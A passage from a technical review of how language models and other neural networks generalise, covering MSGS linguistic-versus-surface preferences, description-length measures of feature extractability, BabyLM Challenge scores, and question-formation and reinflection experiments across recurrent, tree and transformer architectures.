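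The trend among the other 12 models is better evidence that the amount of text matters. All 12 were trained on the same kinds of text in about the same proportions, and the 10M, 100M and 1B models all had 125 million parameters. The amount of computation varied, but two of the three training schedules used at 100M words were also used at 1B (up to 31,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, and up to 100,000 steps on batches of 512). Early stopping may have shortened some runs. Still, the 1B models switched to the linguistic feature with less inoculation than the 100M models, and the difference in computation seems too small to be the main reason.

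The 1M models are harder to interpret. They had only 45 million parameters, because Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks to avoid overfitting. They were also very poor language models. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among when it predicts a word, was between 134 and 153, compared with below 12 for the 10M models. Their failure to switch to linguistic features may be due more to poor language modelling than to a strong preference for surface features.

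The later results help with the other confounds. BERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia and books, about 3.3 billion words according to Warstadt and Bowman, and BERT-base was close to balanced on average between linguistic and surface features. A linguistic preference on about half of the tasks therefore doesn't seem to require the news and web pages that RoBERTa-base was trained on.

More computation on a limited amount of text doesn't seem to be enough to produce a preference for linguistic features. The new models in *More Room for Language* trained for 15,625 steps on batches of 32,768 sequences, each 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. That is about 65 billion tokens, or more than a hundred passes over their 400 million words, yet their overall averages were still between −0.47 and −0.55. The comparison with BERT isn't clean, since the new models had a different design and used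 only the most visited Wikipedia articles. But like the 2020 trend, it suggests that the amount of distinct text matters.

Whether the trend continues is less clear. Warstadt and colleagues expected more pretraining to produce a more consistent preference, because RoBERTa-base appeared to be partway through the switch. On the reduced version of MSGS in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, RoBERTa-base scored 0.24 and Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, scored 0.26. Llama 2 learns by predicting the next word instead of hidden ones, so data isn't the only difference. Even so, if more text were enough to complete the switch, an increase this large should have had a visible effect. Llama 2 is far behind current models, and their performance can't be inferred from its score.

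### Ease of extraction as a rival explanation

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how easily the model can extract it, compared with competing features, and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against those competitors. This explanation doesn't treat preference as something the model has to learn separately.

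A puzzle about BERT motivated MSGS. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet classifiers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against relying on word overlap, since 10% of the examples with this kind of overlap had a different label. In MSGS, by contrast, 1% of disambiguating data was enough to change the behaviour of most models. Sentence meaning may be much harder to extract than the grammatical features in MSGS, which would explain the difference.

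To measure ease of extraction, Lovering and colleagues used minimum description length (MDL). Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the same sentences, and the sender has to transmit a yes/no label for each one. If they know nothing about the labels, each costs one bit. But they can send the labels in blocks and train a classifier on the blocks already sent. The sender then pays only to the extent that the classifier fails to predict the next block. The total cost in bits is

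$$\text{MDL} = -\sum_{i} \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the sentences and labels in block $i$, and $p_{i-1}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to those labels after training on all earlier blocks. For the first block, this probability is uniform over the possible labels. If a classifier learns a feature from a few examples, most blocks add almost nothing to the MDL, so it is low. A feature that takes thousands of examples to learn has a high MDL, even if the classifier reaches perfect accuracy. The MSGS controls do not detect this difference.

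Suppose $t$ is the target feature, which always determines the correct label, and $s$ is a competing feature that usually occurs with it. Lovering and colleagues define the relative extractability of the target as MDL($s$)/MDL($t$). A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than its competitor. They predicted that a model would need less evidence to rely on the target when this ratio is higher.

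They first tried this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network without pretraining. The competing feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was slightly above 1, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples had the competing feature without the target. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network still made errors when a large share of its training examples had the competing feature without the target.

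The main experiment used 20 datasets of generated English sentences, each with 2,000 training examples. Models had to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Some datasets tested subject-verb agreement, some tested words like "ever" that need a context such as a negation, and some tested gaps like the missing object in "I know what you recognized". The competing features included sentence length, the presence of particular words, and tense. Warstadt and Bowman point out that the labels in this experiment correspond to judgements of acceptability, whereas in MSGS the link between a feature and a label is arbitrary.

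For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model's F-score (a measure of classification accuracy) exceeded 0.99. They then correlated this share with the MDL ratio across datasets. A perfect match with their prediction would give a rank correlation of −1.

| Model | Correlation between the MDL ratio and the evidence needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
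| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the ratio was high, the models used the target feature even with no counterexamples. This matches the MSGS results for length, where most models used the linguistic feature without inoculation.

### How far ease of extraction explains MSGS

The account fits the rest of the MSGS pattern reasonably well. Title case is the hardest surface feature to displace, and it should be very easy to detect because it affects nearly every word in a sentence. Pretraining should make grammatical features easier to extract while leaving the easiest surface features about as easy as before, which would explain why models with more pretraining need less inoculation. A model could then represent a grammatical feature without preferring it, because preferring it would require extracting it about as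 easily as "the" or a capital letter.

This reading is so far only plausible, because neither group computed description lengths for the MSGS tasks. In the four datasets from Lovering and colleagues where length was the competing feature, BERT needed between 28 and 94 bits to extract length and between 183 and 443 bits to extract the grammatical feature. These figures suggest that length should be a strong competitor in MSGS, but it is the weakest. The likely reason is that the two groups built the feature differently. Grammatical sentences are longer in Lovering and colleagues' datasets, whereas in MSGS a model has to judge whether a sentence exceeds a particular number of words. Ease of extraction depends on how a dataset implements a feature, and may differ between datasets even when the feature has the same name.

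For RoBERTa, the MDL of the competing feature alone had a correlation of −0.73 with the evidence needed, almost the same as the full ratio. The MDL of the grammatical feature alone had a correlation of only 0.14. This may be because the competing features varied far more in difficulty. For BERT, they ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits, while the grammatical features ranged from 93 to 443. But the explanation of the MSGS trend depends on grammatical features becoming easier to extract as pretraining increases, which an experiment with fully pretrained models cannot test. Measuring the MDL of each MSGS feature in models pretrained on 1M to 30B words would test this directly. If the account is right, the form of the main verb should be about as easy to extract as the presence of "the" in RoBERTa-base, and considerably harder in the 1B models.

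Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. To test this, they suggest making a feature easier to extract through extra training on a related task, such as parsing, and then checking whether the model relies on it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding that models tend to use easily extracted features to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, but it doesn't settle whether ease of extraction is the cause.

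## MSGS scores of small models in the BabyLM Challenge

RoBERTa models pretrained on 100 million words of Wikipedia and books followed surface features on MSGS. In 2023, 31 teams tried to train better models on the same amount of text in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. The organisers supplied the text. Over half of it was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles, and about 5% was speech to children. Teams could train on it as many times as they liked. The Strict-Small track allowed 10M words and the Strict track 100M, while the Loose track also allowed other data, such as images or music. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, announced a second round with different tracks, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on a third. The scores below come from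 the first round.

### A smaller MSGS

The organisers kept MSGS hidden until two weeks before the results were due, so that teams could not tailor their models to it. Their reduced version has 11 tasks. Six are ambiguous tasks, each of which pairs one of three linguistic features (syntactic position, syntactic category and syntactic construction) with one of two surface features (lexical content and relative position). The other five are control tasks, one for each feature.

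This selection leaves out three surface features: length, which was the weakest competitor in the earlier experiments, and orthography and absolute position, which were the two strongest. It also leaves out morphology. The organisers removed every sentence containing a word that occurs fewer than two times in the 10M-word corpus, leaving about 6,600 to 9,200 training sentences per task. They warn that scores on the filtered data are not directly comparable with scores on the original data.

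*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives the LBS on each ambiguous task for the three best entries in each track, the best baseline in two tracks, and two models with far more pretraining. In the table, "lexical" means the competing surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the", and "order" means it is whether "the" comes before "a".

| Model | Pretraining | Main verb / lexical | Main verb / order | Adjective / lexical | Adjective / order | Construction / lexical | Construction / order | Average |
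|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2T tokens | −0.77 | −0.96 | −0.19 | −0.74 | 0.93 | 0.23 | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30B words | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.36 | −0.57 | 0.46 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| ELC-BERT | 100M words | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.46 | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.46 | 0.10 |
| Boot-BERT | 100M words | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.34 | −0.58 | 0.37 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| McGill-BERT | 100M words | −0.99 | −0.73 | 0.17 | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
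| OPT-125M (baseline) | 100M words | −0.76 | −0.99 | 0.34 | −0.60 | 0.35 | −0.70 | −0.39 |
| ELC-BERT | 10M words | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.59 | 0.02 | −0.71 | −0.01 |
| MLSM | 10M words | −0.99 | −0.49 | −0.03 | −0.44 | 0.31 | −0.56 | −0.37 |
| McGill-BERT | 10M words | −1.00 | −0.79 | −0.35 | −0.42 | −0.68 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 10M words | −0.72 | −0.77 | 0.13 | −0.68 | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
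| Contextualizer | Loose track | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.35 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| McGill-BERT | Loose track | −0.99 | −0.86 | −0.66 | −0.46 | −0.56 | −0.97 | −0.75 |
| BabyStories | Loose track | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.23 | −0.78 | −0.24 | −0.99 | −0.71 |

Of the 78 scores, 55 are negative. Only Contextualizer and the 100M-word ELC-BERT have positive averages. ELC-BERT scores higher than Llama 2 on four of the six tasks. One of these is main verb / order, the only task that sets clause structure against word order, on which ELC-BERT scores 0.97 and Llama 2 scores −0.96. Llama 2 does much better on the two construction tasks, perhaps because the adjectives these tasks depend on are easier to learn from trillions of words.

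*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* also gives each model an overall MSGS score. These scores look much better, with 0.47 for ELC-BERT and 0.58 for Contextualizer, alongside the 0.24 and 0.26 already given for RoBERTa-base and Llama 2. But they appear to average all 11 tasks, including the controls, so they are not linguistic bias scores. Contextualizer's average of 0.58 over 11 tasks gives a total of 6.38, of which its six ambiguous tasks contribute 1.43. That leaves 4.95 for the five controls, or 0.99 each, which is what a model that detects every feature would get. The same calculation gives plausible control scores for all the other models. RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 therefore both lean towards surface features on this version of MSGS, and Llama 2 leans only slightly less despite being much larger.

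RoBERTa-base's score of −0.95 on main verb / lexical is odd, because in 2020 the same model usually ignored "the" and followed the linguistic feature. The filtered data and different fine-tuning settings may explain the change, but it could also be chance, since scores on this task vary greatly between runs.

### What ELC-BERT changes

ELC-BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, the input to layer $n$ is the plain sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers:

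$$h^{\text{in}}_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} h^{\text{out}}_i$$

Here $h^{\text{out}}_0$ is the embedding. Every earlier layer counts equally. Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, let each layer learn how much to take from each earlier one:

$$h^{\text{in}}_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \alpha_{i,n}\, h^{\text{out}}_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \alpha_{i,n} = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,n}$ are positive and are learned during pretraining along with the rest of the network. At the start, the largest weight is on the layer just below, so the third layer, for example, takes about 58% of its input from the second layer and 21% each from the first layer and the embedding. Each layer consists of an attention step, which combines information from different words, followed by a step that processes each word separately. The second step normally receives the layer's original input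 as well as the result of attention, but in the 100M-word ELC-BERT entry it receives only the result of attention.

The baselines are a poor comparison for judging these changes. The organisers trained them for 20 passes over the text, whereas ELC-BERT was trained for more than 450 passes over the 100M words and more than 2,000 over the 10M. ELC-BERT also builds on LTG-BERT, an earlier design for small corpora with several other modifications. Charpentier and Samuel therefore pretrained a plain LTG-BERT with the same settings, along with several variants of their own model. They fine-tuned each 100M-word model nine times per task, using three random seeds at each of three learning rates.

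| Model (100M words) | Difference from LTG-BERT | Average LBS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT | None | −0.42 | 0.2 |
| Zero initialisation | Learned layer weights, all equal at the start | −0.38 | 0.3 |
| Weighted output | The same, and the final word prediction also uses a weighted sum of all layers | −0.28 | 0.2 |
| Normalisation | Zero initialisation, with every layer's output scaled to the same size | −0.13 | 0.4 |
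| ELC-BERT as entered | Learned weights that start out favouring the layer below, and the changed second step | −0.26 | 0.5 |

Charpentier and Samuel conclude that ELC-BERT is significantly better than LTG-BERT on MSGS, and their significance test supports this. But the zero-initialisation variant, which comes closest to isolating the learned weights, gains only 0.04 and isn't significantly better than LTG-BERT on the same test. The larger gains come when the weights are combined with something else. With 10M words there is no gain (ELC-BERT scores −0.45 and LTG-BERT −0.43). The nine runs also differ only in fine-tuning, so they don't test whether a second pretraining run of the same design would score as well. These results are reasonable evidence that some versions of ELC-BERT beat LTG-BERT, but they don't establish that choosing between layers is the reason.

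In the normalised variant, the first five layers give extra weight to the embedding, and the next five mostly ignore the lowest layers. Charpentier and Samuel suggest that the early layers handle surface information and the later ones more linguistic information. That would fit the higher MSGS score, but they didn't test this explanation, for instance by altering the weights and measuring the effect on MSGS.

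### What Contextualizer changes

Contextualizer changes the training data rather than the network. In ordinary training, a passage from a children's book has the same text around it on every pass. Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed (2023), in *Towards more human-like language models based on contextualizer pretraining strategy*, cut the corpus into chunks and joined each chunk to others from different contexts, many of them irrelevant to it. They did this 40 times for each chunk, which turned 100M words into as many training samples as 4 billion words would provide. The model trains on samples from one source at a time (subtitles, then Wikipedia, say), with the sources in a random order on each pass. The method is meant to imitate how a child meets the same concept in many unrelated situations.

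*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that Contextualizer's recombined text worked better than 40 passes over the same text without recombination, so repetition alone doesn't explain the model's overall success. The organisers don't report MSGS scores for the two versions, though, and a single run can be most misleading on MSGS. They credit "principled approaches to curriculum learning" for the high MSGS score. But thirteen teams tried a curriculum, usually by putting easier text first, and most found no consistent improvement on the challenge's tasks. If the training data explains Contextualizer's score, the recombined contexts seem a likelier cause than the order.

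Contextualizer's result with 10M words is also discouraging. Its overall MSGS score in the Strict-Small track was only 0.127, according to the competition leaderboard reproduced by Charpentier and Samuel. If its five control scores averaged between 0.7 and 1, its average LBS on the ambiguous tasks was between −0.35 and −0.60. The same method therefore produced one of the best scores with 100M words and an ordinary one with 10M. It may need more text to work, or the 100M-word result may have been luck.

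### How much scores vary between runs

Luck could well affect these scores, judging by the repeated runs of ELC-BERT. On main verb / lexical, the 100M-word model averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.88. Scores range from −1 to 1, so a spread this wide around zero means that most runs were close to one extreme or the other. Some fine-tuned copies classified sentences almost entirely by the main verb and others almost entirely by "the", although all of them started from the same pretrained network, so the average describes none of them well. Runs varied much less on adjective / order, where the standard deviation was only 0.03.

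| Task | ELC-BERT, competition score (100M words) | ELC-BERT, nine-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb / lexical | 0.71 | −0.01 ± 0.88 |
| Main verb / order | 0.97 | 0.44 ± 0.57 |
| Adjective / lexical | 0.46 | 0.01 ± 0.15 |
| Adjective / order | −0.53 | −0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Construction / lexical | −0.51 | −0.64 ± 0.29 |
| Construction / order | −0.46 | −0.81 ± 0.10 |

ELC-BERT scored higher in the competition than over repeated runs on all six tasks, and its overall average was 0.10 in the competition but −0.26 over repeated runs. Luck could explain higher scores on one or two tasks, but higher scores on all six suggest that the team entered its better runs or used different fine-tuning settings, which the rules allowed. Either way, the positive average is not ELC-BERT's typical result.

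The gap is even larger for the 10M-word model, which scored 0.95 on main verb / lexical in the competition but averaged −0.86 in repeated runs. In this case, the two results may come from different pretrained networks, because Charpentier and Samuel list a different pretraining schedule for the model they submitted. If so, a slight change in how the same design is pretrained can reverse the preference.

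Some of these models also scored poorly on the controls. In Charpentier and Samuel's runs with 100M words, LTG-BERT averaged 0.50 on the relative position control and 0.65 on the adjective control. The 0.7 cut-off that Warstadt and colleagues used would probably exclude four of its six ambiguous scores, including the one for main verb / order. ELC-BERT passes all five controls on average, so part of its advantage over LTG-BERT may come from detecting features better rather than from preferring different ones. The OPT baseline scored 0.14 on the control for whether a sentence contains "the", which looks more like a result of failed fine-tuning than of its grammatical knowledge.

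*More Room for Language* provides a larger set of repeated runs, with 20 on each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, combining five fine-tuning seeds with four learning rates. During pretraining, the researchers gave the model a paraphrase of the passage it was processing instead of having it retrieve relevant text. They then replaced the retrieval part with a linear layer and tested the language model by itself.

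The largest model averaged −0.37 when trained with retrieval and −0.47 when trained without it. In the smaller models, retrieval had almost no effect. When the researchers added the linear layer to the largest model without retrieval, to check that the layer itself made no difference, the average rose from −0.47 to −0.40. They attribute this rise to the high variation of MSGS scores. If so, variation could also explain much of the 0.10 gain from retrieval, even though each average covers 400 runs. That would make the gain weak evidence for their interpretation of the syntactic tests as a whole, which is that retrieval frees a model to learn more about grammar.

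### Good grammar scores and poor MSGS scores

The BabyLM organisers also tested the models on BLiMP, a set of minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one respect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would get 50%. Boot-BERT got 86% of pairs right and RoBERTa-base 87%, though both have negative average scores on MSGS. The best entries came within about three percentage points of human performance.

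A supplementary set of minimal pairs tests the fronting of auxiliaries in questions. RoBERTa-base got 98% of these right and BabyStories 79%, yet they scored −0.94 and −0.99 on main verb / order. These results are compatible because minimal pairs test whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence, while the ambiguous MSGS tasks test which feature it uses. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) found a similar pattern with two very small entries to the 10M-word track. Their models generally scored higher on the control tasks, mostly above 0.9, than on the ambiguous ones.

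A better BLiMP score does not predict a better MSGS score among closely related models. In Charpentier and Samuel's comparison, LTG-BERT and four versions of ELC-BERT all scored between 84.9% and 86.1% on BLiMP, while their MSGS averages ranged from −0.42 to −0.13. LTG-BERT had the lowest MSGS average but scored slightly higher on BLiMP than the ELC-BERT version with the highest MSGS average.

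## Rewriting tasks and the effect of network architecture

A network outputs a whole sentence in a rewriting task, rather than only a 1 or a 0 as in MSGS, so its mistakes reveal more about the rule it uses. Most of the networks in this section start from random weights, so pretraining can't explain how they generalise.

### The two datasets

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues built two rewriting tasks, question formation and tense reinflection, from one small grammar with about 75 words. Each task has 100,000 training examples, 10,000 ordinary test examples and 10,000 generalisation examples. As in 2018, a marker indicates whether the network should copy or transform each sentence.

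In question formation, the training data leave out one combination of sentence type and instruction.

| Sentence type | Copy | Turn into a question |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak. | In training | In training |
| The newts do see my yak who does fly. | In training | In training |
| The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | In training | Withheld |

In tense reinflection, the network turns a past-tense sentence into the present. The past form "swam" is the same for one zebra or several, so the network has to choose between "swims" and "swim". The hierarchical rule makes each verb agree with its subject, while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun. The rules give different results for "My zebra by the yaks swam", where "yaks" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. The hierarchical rule gives "My zebra by the yaks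 swims" and the linear rule gives "My zebra by the yaks swim". Sentences like this appear in training only as past-tense sentences to be copied.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) removed the copy examples, which make up half the training data, and retrained transformers on the rest. Accuracy on the withheld questions fell sharply, while accuracy on reinflection hardly changed. They suggest that accuracy on questions fell because, without the copies, a network never sees a subject with a relative clause before the test. The copies in the question data also contain indirect evidence from agreement, as in "My walrus by the yaks does read". The reinflection data contain none, because every present-tense sentence that would supply it is withheld.

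### Scoring the outputs

Full-sentence accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct in every word, works well on the ordinary test set. But on the withheld questions, most of the 2020 networks rarely produced the exact output of either rule, so McCoy and colleagues relied on first-word accuracy, as they had in 2018. For most network types, the first word was one of the sentence's two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a first-word accuracy of 0.05 means the network fronted the first auxiliary in nearly all the other cases. The generalisation set again omits sentences that a network could get right by matching the subject's number.

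The equivalent measure for reinflection is main-verb accuracy, the share of outputs with the right form of the main verb. The networks chose the right verb at least 87% of the time, so most errors were in whether it was singular or plural.

### Recurrent networks

Each of the 2020 networks has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In the sequential versions, the encoder reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. The simple recurrent network (SRN) is the most basic sequential design. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) add gates that control what the network retains.

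McCoy and colleagues combined each design with no attention, location-based attention, or content-based attention. Without attention, the decoder receives only the encoder's final state. With either kind of attention, it can also use the encoder's earlier states, but only content-based attention uses the contents of those states to determine how much weight each one gets.

They trained 100 copies of each combination. The table gives the medians, and those for two designs meant to favour hierarchical structure. One SRN has no scores on the generalisation sets because it never learned the tasks.

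| Network | Attention | Question task, ordinary test (full sentence) | Withheld questions (first word) | Withheld reinflections (main verb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | None | 0.00 | – | – |
| SRN | Location | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| SRN | Content | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU | None | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU | Location | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GRU | Content | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | None | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
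| LSTM | Location | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Content | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | None | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tree network | None | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Small design choices have large effects on the question task, and these are hard to predict. Location-based attention raises the GRU's score from 0.01 to 0.78 but barely changes the LSTM's. Content-based attention gives the SRN its best score but the GRU a poor one. Scores also vary widely between copies of the same design, ranging from 0.17 to 0.90 for the SRN with content-based attention.

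McCoy and colleagues could partly explain the gap between GRUs and LSTMs. A GRU keeps the values in its hidden state between −1 and 1, whereas the values in part of an LSTM's memory have no limit. An unlimited value can serve as a counter, and a network that counts words can easily track which auxiliary came first. They tested this by changing the limits in the versions with location-based attention. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its first-word accuracy from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the GRU's limit lowered the GRU's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.54.

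The GRU with location-based attention doesn't have a general hierarchical bias, although its results on questions alone suggest one. Such a bias should appear whenever the training data fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule, but in reinflection this GRU almost always made the verb agree with the most recent noun. Something specific to the question data must have led it to choose the main auxiliary, perhaps the frequency of certain word sequences. McCoy and colleagues say that the relevant bias isn't hierarchical, but that they don't know what it is.

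### Networks built around trees

The ordered-neurons LSTM ranks the values in its memory and never updates a higher-ranked value more than a lower-ranked one. The higher-ranked values therefore tend to last longer and could hold information about larger phrases. The network receives no information about what the phrases are. It scored 0.05 on both tasks, no better than an ordinary LSTM.

McCoy and colleagues gave the tree network the correct tree for both the input and the output. The encoder combines the representations of two neighbouring words or phrases into one for the phrase they form, and repeats this until a single representation covers the sentence. The decoder does the reverse, splitting each phrase into two until it reaches words. With a tree encoder and a sequential decoder, first-word accuracy was only 0.13. With a sequential encoder and a tree decoder, it was 0.90, but the network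 got none of the ordinary test sentences entirely right.

The network with a tree-based encoder and decoder also got every word right in 69% of the withheld questions. All the other networks, including those with high first-word accuracy, scored close to 0%.

The output tree may make the question task easier. In "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" the relative clause has a place for an auxiliary and the main clause no longer does, so the tree fits the hierarchical answer but not the linear one. The tree doesn't help in this way with reinflection, since "swims" and "swim" fit the same tree, so the reinflection score of 0.94 is better evidence of a hierarchical preference. But Ahuja and colleagues point out that the first noun in these sentences is always the subject of the main verb. A network could therefore get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun, which is another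 linear rule.

### Wrong trees, brackets and unambiguous data

McCoy and colleagues tested whether tree networks generalise hierarchically only because they can't learn a linear rule. They trained tree networks and sequential GRUs on data that clearly supported either the hierarchical or the linear rule. On questions, both kinds of network reached 100% first-word accuracy whichever rule the data supported. On reinflection, the tree network reached 99% and the GRU 91%, again for both rules. Both designs can therefore learn either rule, and their different results on ambiguous data come from inductive bias.

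Unlike the others, the tree network was also given the correct parse, so two further experiments separated the effect of the tree-shaped computation from the effect of the parse information.

| Network | Information about phrases | Questions (first word) | Reinflection (main verb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential GRU | None | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Sequential GRU | Correct phrases, marked with brackets | 0.35 | 0.00 |
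| Tree network | Wrong trees, always branching to the right | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree network | Correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Neither ingredient was enough alone. Brackets helped with questions but not with reinflection, and even on questions the GRU still fronted the first auxiliary more often than the main one.

A later result is more favourable to writing structure into the input. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compared transformers trained on text with added tokens marking tree structure against controls given pause tokens instead. In one setting, the models with tree tokens scored more than 11 points higher on BLiMP, the minimal-pair benchmark. Shuffling the structural tokens lowered the scores substantially, so the benefit did not come just from the extra tokens. But as the BabyLM results showed, a higher BLiMP score does not necessarily mean a stronger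 preference for structure.

McCoy and colleagues also tried giving a network clear evidence about structure from another task. They trained a GRU without attention on both tasks at once, making one unambiguously hierarchical and leaving the other ambiguous. This raised accuracy on the ambiguous task only slightly, to 0.09 for questions and 0.17 for reinflection. They suspected that the two sets of sentences looked too different because only the questions used auxiliaries, so they added auxiliaries to the reinflection sentences. Accuracy then rose to 0.99 on ambiguous reinflection but was 0.01 on ambiguous questions.

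McCoy and colleagues doubt that this is a rule carrying over from one task to the other, although it looks like one. The question data include copies such as "My zebras by the yak do read", the kind of output withheld from reinflection training, and the network may have learned agreement from those copies. No reinflection example contains the kind of question withheld from training on the other task, which would explain why the effect ran in only one direction.

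They concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the network itself, at least when it learns from text alone. But ordinary networks, with no trees in their design, can still acquire structured representations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced networks' internal representations with an equation that pairs each word with a role, such as "subject" or "object", and the networks' behaviour hardly changed. They used the same method to edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. As in MSGS, though, networks may not rely on such representations when a simpler rule also fits.

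### Transformers trained to map input to output

The 2020 experiments did not include transformers, which by then had replaced recurrent networks in most language research. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small transformers from scratch and compared them with GRUs and LSTMs on four tasks. They ran each design ten times.

On question formation, the transformers followed the linear rule more consistently than any other network tested. Their median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, with almost no variation between runs, while the best recurrent design reached 32.9%. On reinflection, both the transformers and the recurrent networks followed the linear rule.

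The third task was negation, in which a network had to turn "The bird will sing because the cat will swim" into "The bird will not sing because the cat will swim". In training, the main clause of a sentence to be negated always came first, so the rule "put 'not' after the first auxiliary" worked as well as "negate the main verb". When test sentences began with a subordinate clause, such as "Because the cat will swim", every design negated the wrong clause almost every time.

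The fourth task required the network to translate a sentence into a logical formula that shows who did what to whom. Training included sentences with "himself" or "herself" and sentences with long subjects such as "the boy by the king", but no sentences with both. "The boy by the king sees himself" means that the boy sees the boy, but the transformers mostly answered that the boy sees the king. They correctly identified the boy as the one who sees, a relation that the training data covered for long subjects, but took "himself" to mean the nearest noun. They therefore relied on word order where the training data left a choice, even though they used structure in the same sentence where the data required it.

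LSTMs without attention did much better on this task, with a median of 65.8% hierarchical answers, but they failed on negation, so a good score on one task was again a poor predictor of the score on another.

Petty and Frank infer that large transformers succeed on grammar tests because of their training data, not their architecture. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they trained their transformers only to produce the output sentence, and Ahuja and colleagues attribute the transformers' linear generalisation to that objective.

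### Transformers that infer their own trees

The tree network's main practical drawback is that someone has to supply the trees. The Tree Transformer, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is supposed to work them out for itself. At each layer, it estimates the probability that two neighbouring words belong to the same phrase. Multiplying these probabilities across the gaps between two more distant words gives the probability that those words share a phrase, and the network reduces the attention between them accordingly. Phrases can only grow from one layer to the next:

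$$a^{(l)} = a^{(l-1)} + \left(1 - a^{(l-1)}\right)\hat{a}^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the probability that two neighbours are in the same phrase at layer $l$, and $\hat{a}^{(l)}$ is that layer's new estimate.

*Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) reports on a Tree Transformer pretrained on 51 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. Its probabilities that neighbouring words belong to the same phrase were close to 50% everywhere in the lowest layer, 75% in the next and 87.5% in the third. The formula that updates these probabilities from layer to layer gives exactly these numbers if every new estimate is one half, which is what the network produces when it favours no join over another. Whatever it had learned about phrases was in very small deviations from these values.

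Those deviations were only partly sensible. In 93% of parses, the network grouped "the" with a following noun before grouping the noun with its verb. But in phrases with an adjective, it joined the determiner to the adjective first in 82% of cases, whereas in most theories of grammar the adjective joins the noun first. It kept a relative clause together as one phrase only about 5% of the time. Ginn suspects that it often just joins the first two words of the sentence.

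Ginn tested for a hierarchical preference with a classification task, because networks that write whole sentences make too many irrelevant errors. The networks learned to detect agreement mistakes from 2,400 sentences on which two rules gave the same answer, one matching the verb to its subject and the other to the nearest noun. They then classified sentences on which the two rules gave different answers. Adding a tree mechanism made almost no difference. Without pretraining, the Tree Transformer had an F-score of 66.1 and an ordinary BERT design 67.4. With pretraining, the scores were 66.7 and 65.5.

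Ginn interprets these scores as a general failure to generalise hierarchically, which seems a little harsh. The networks got roughly two-thirds of the test sentences right. Guessing would have got about half right, and consistently following the nearest noun would have got them all wrong. The networks' behaviour was mixed, leaning somewhat towards the subject rule.

### Adding a stack

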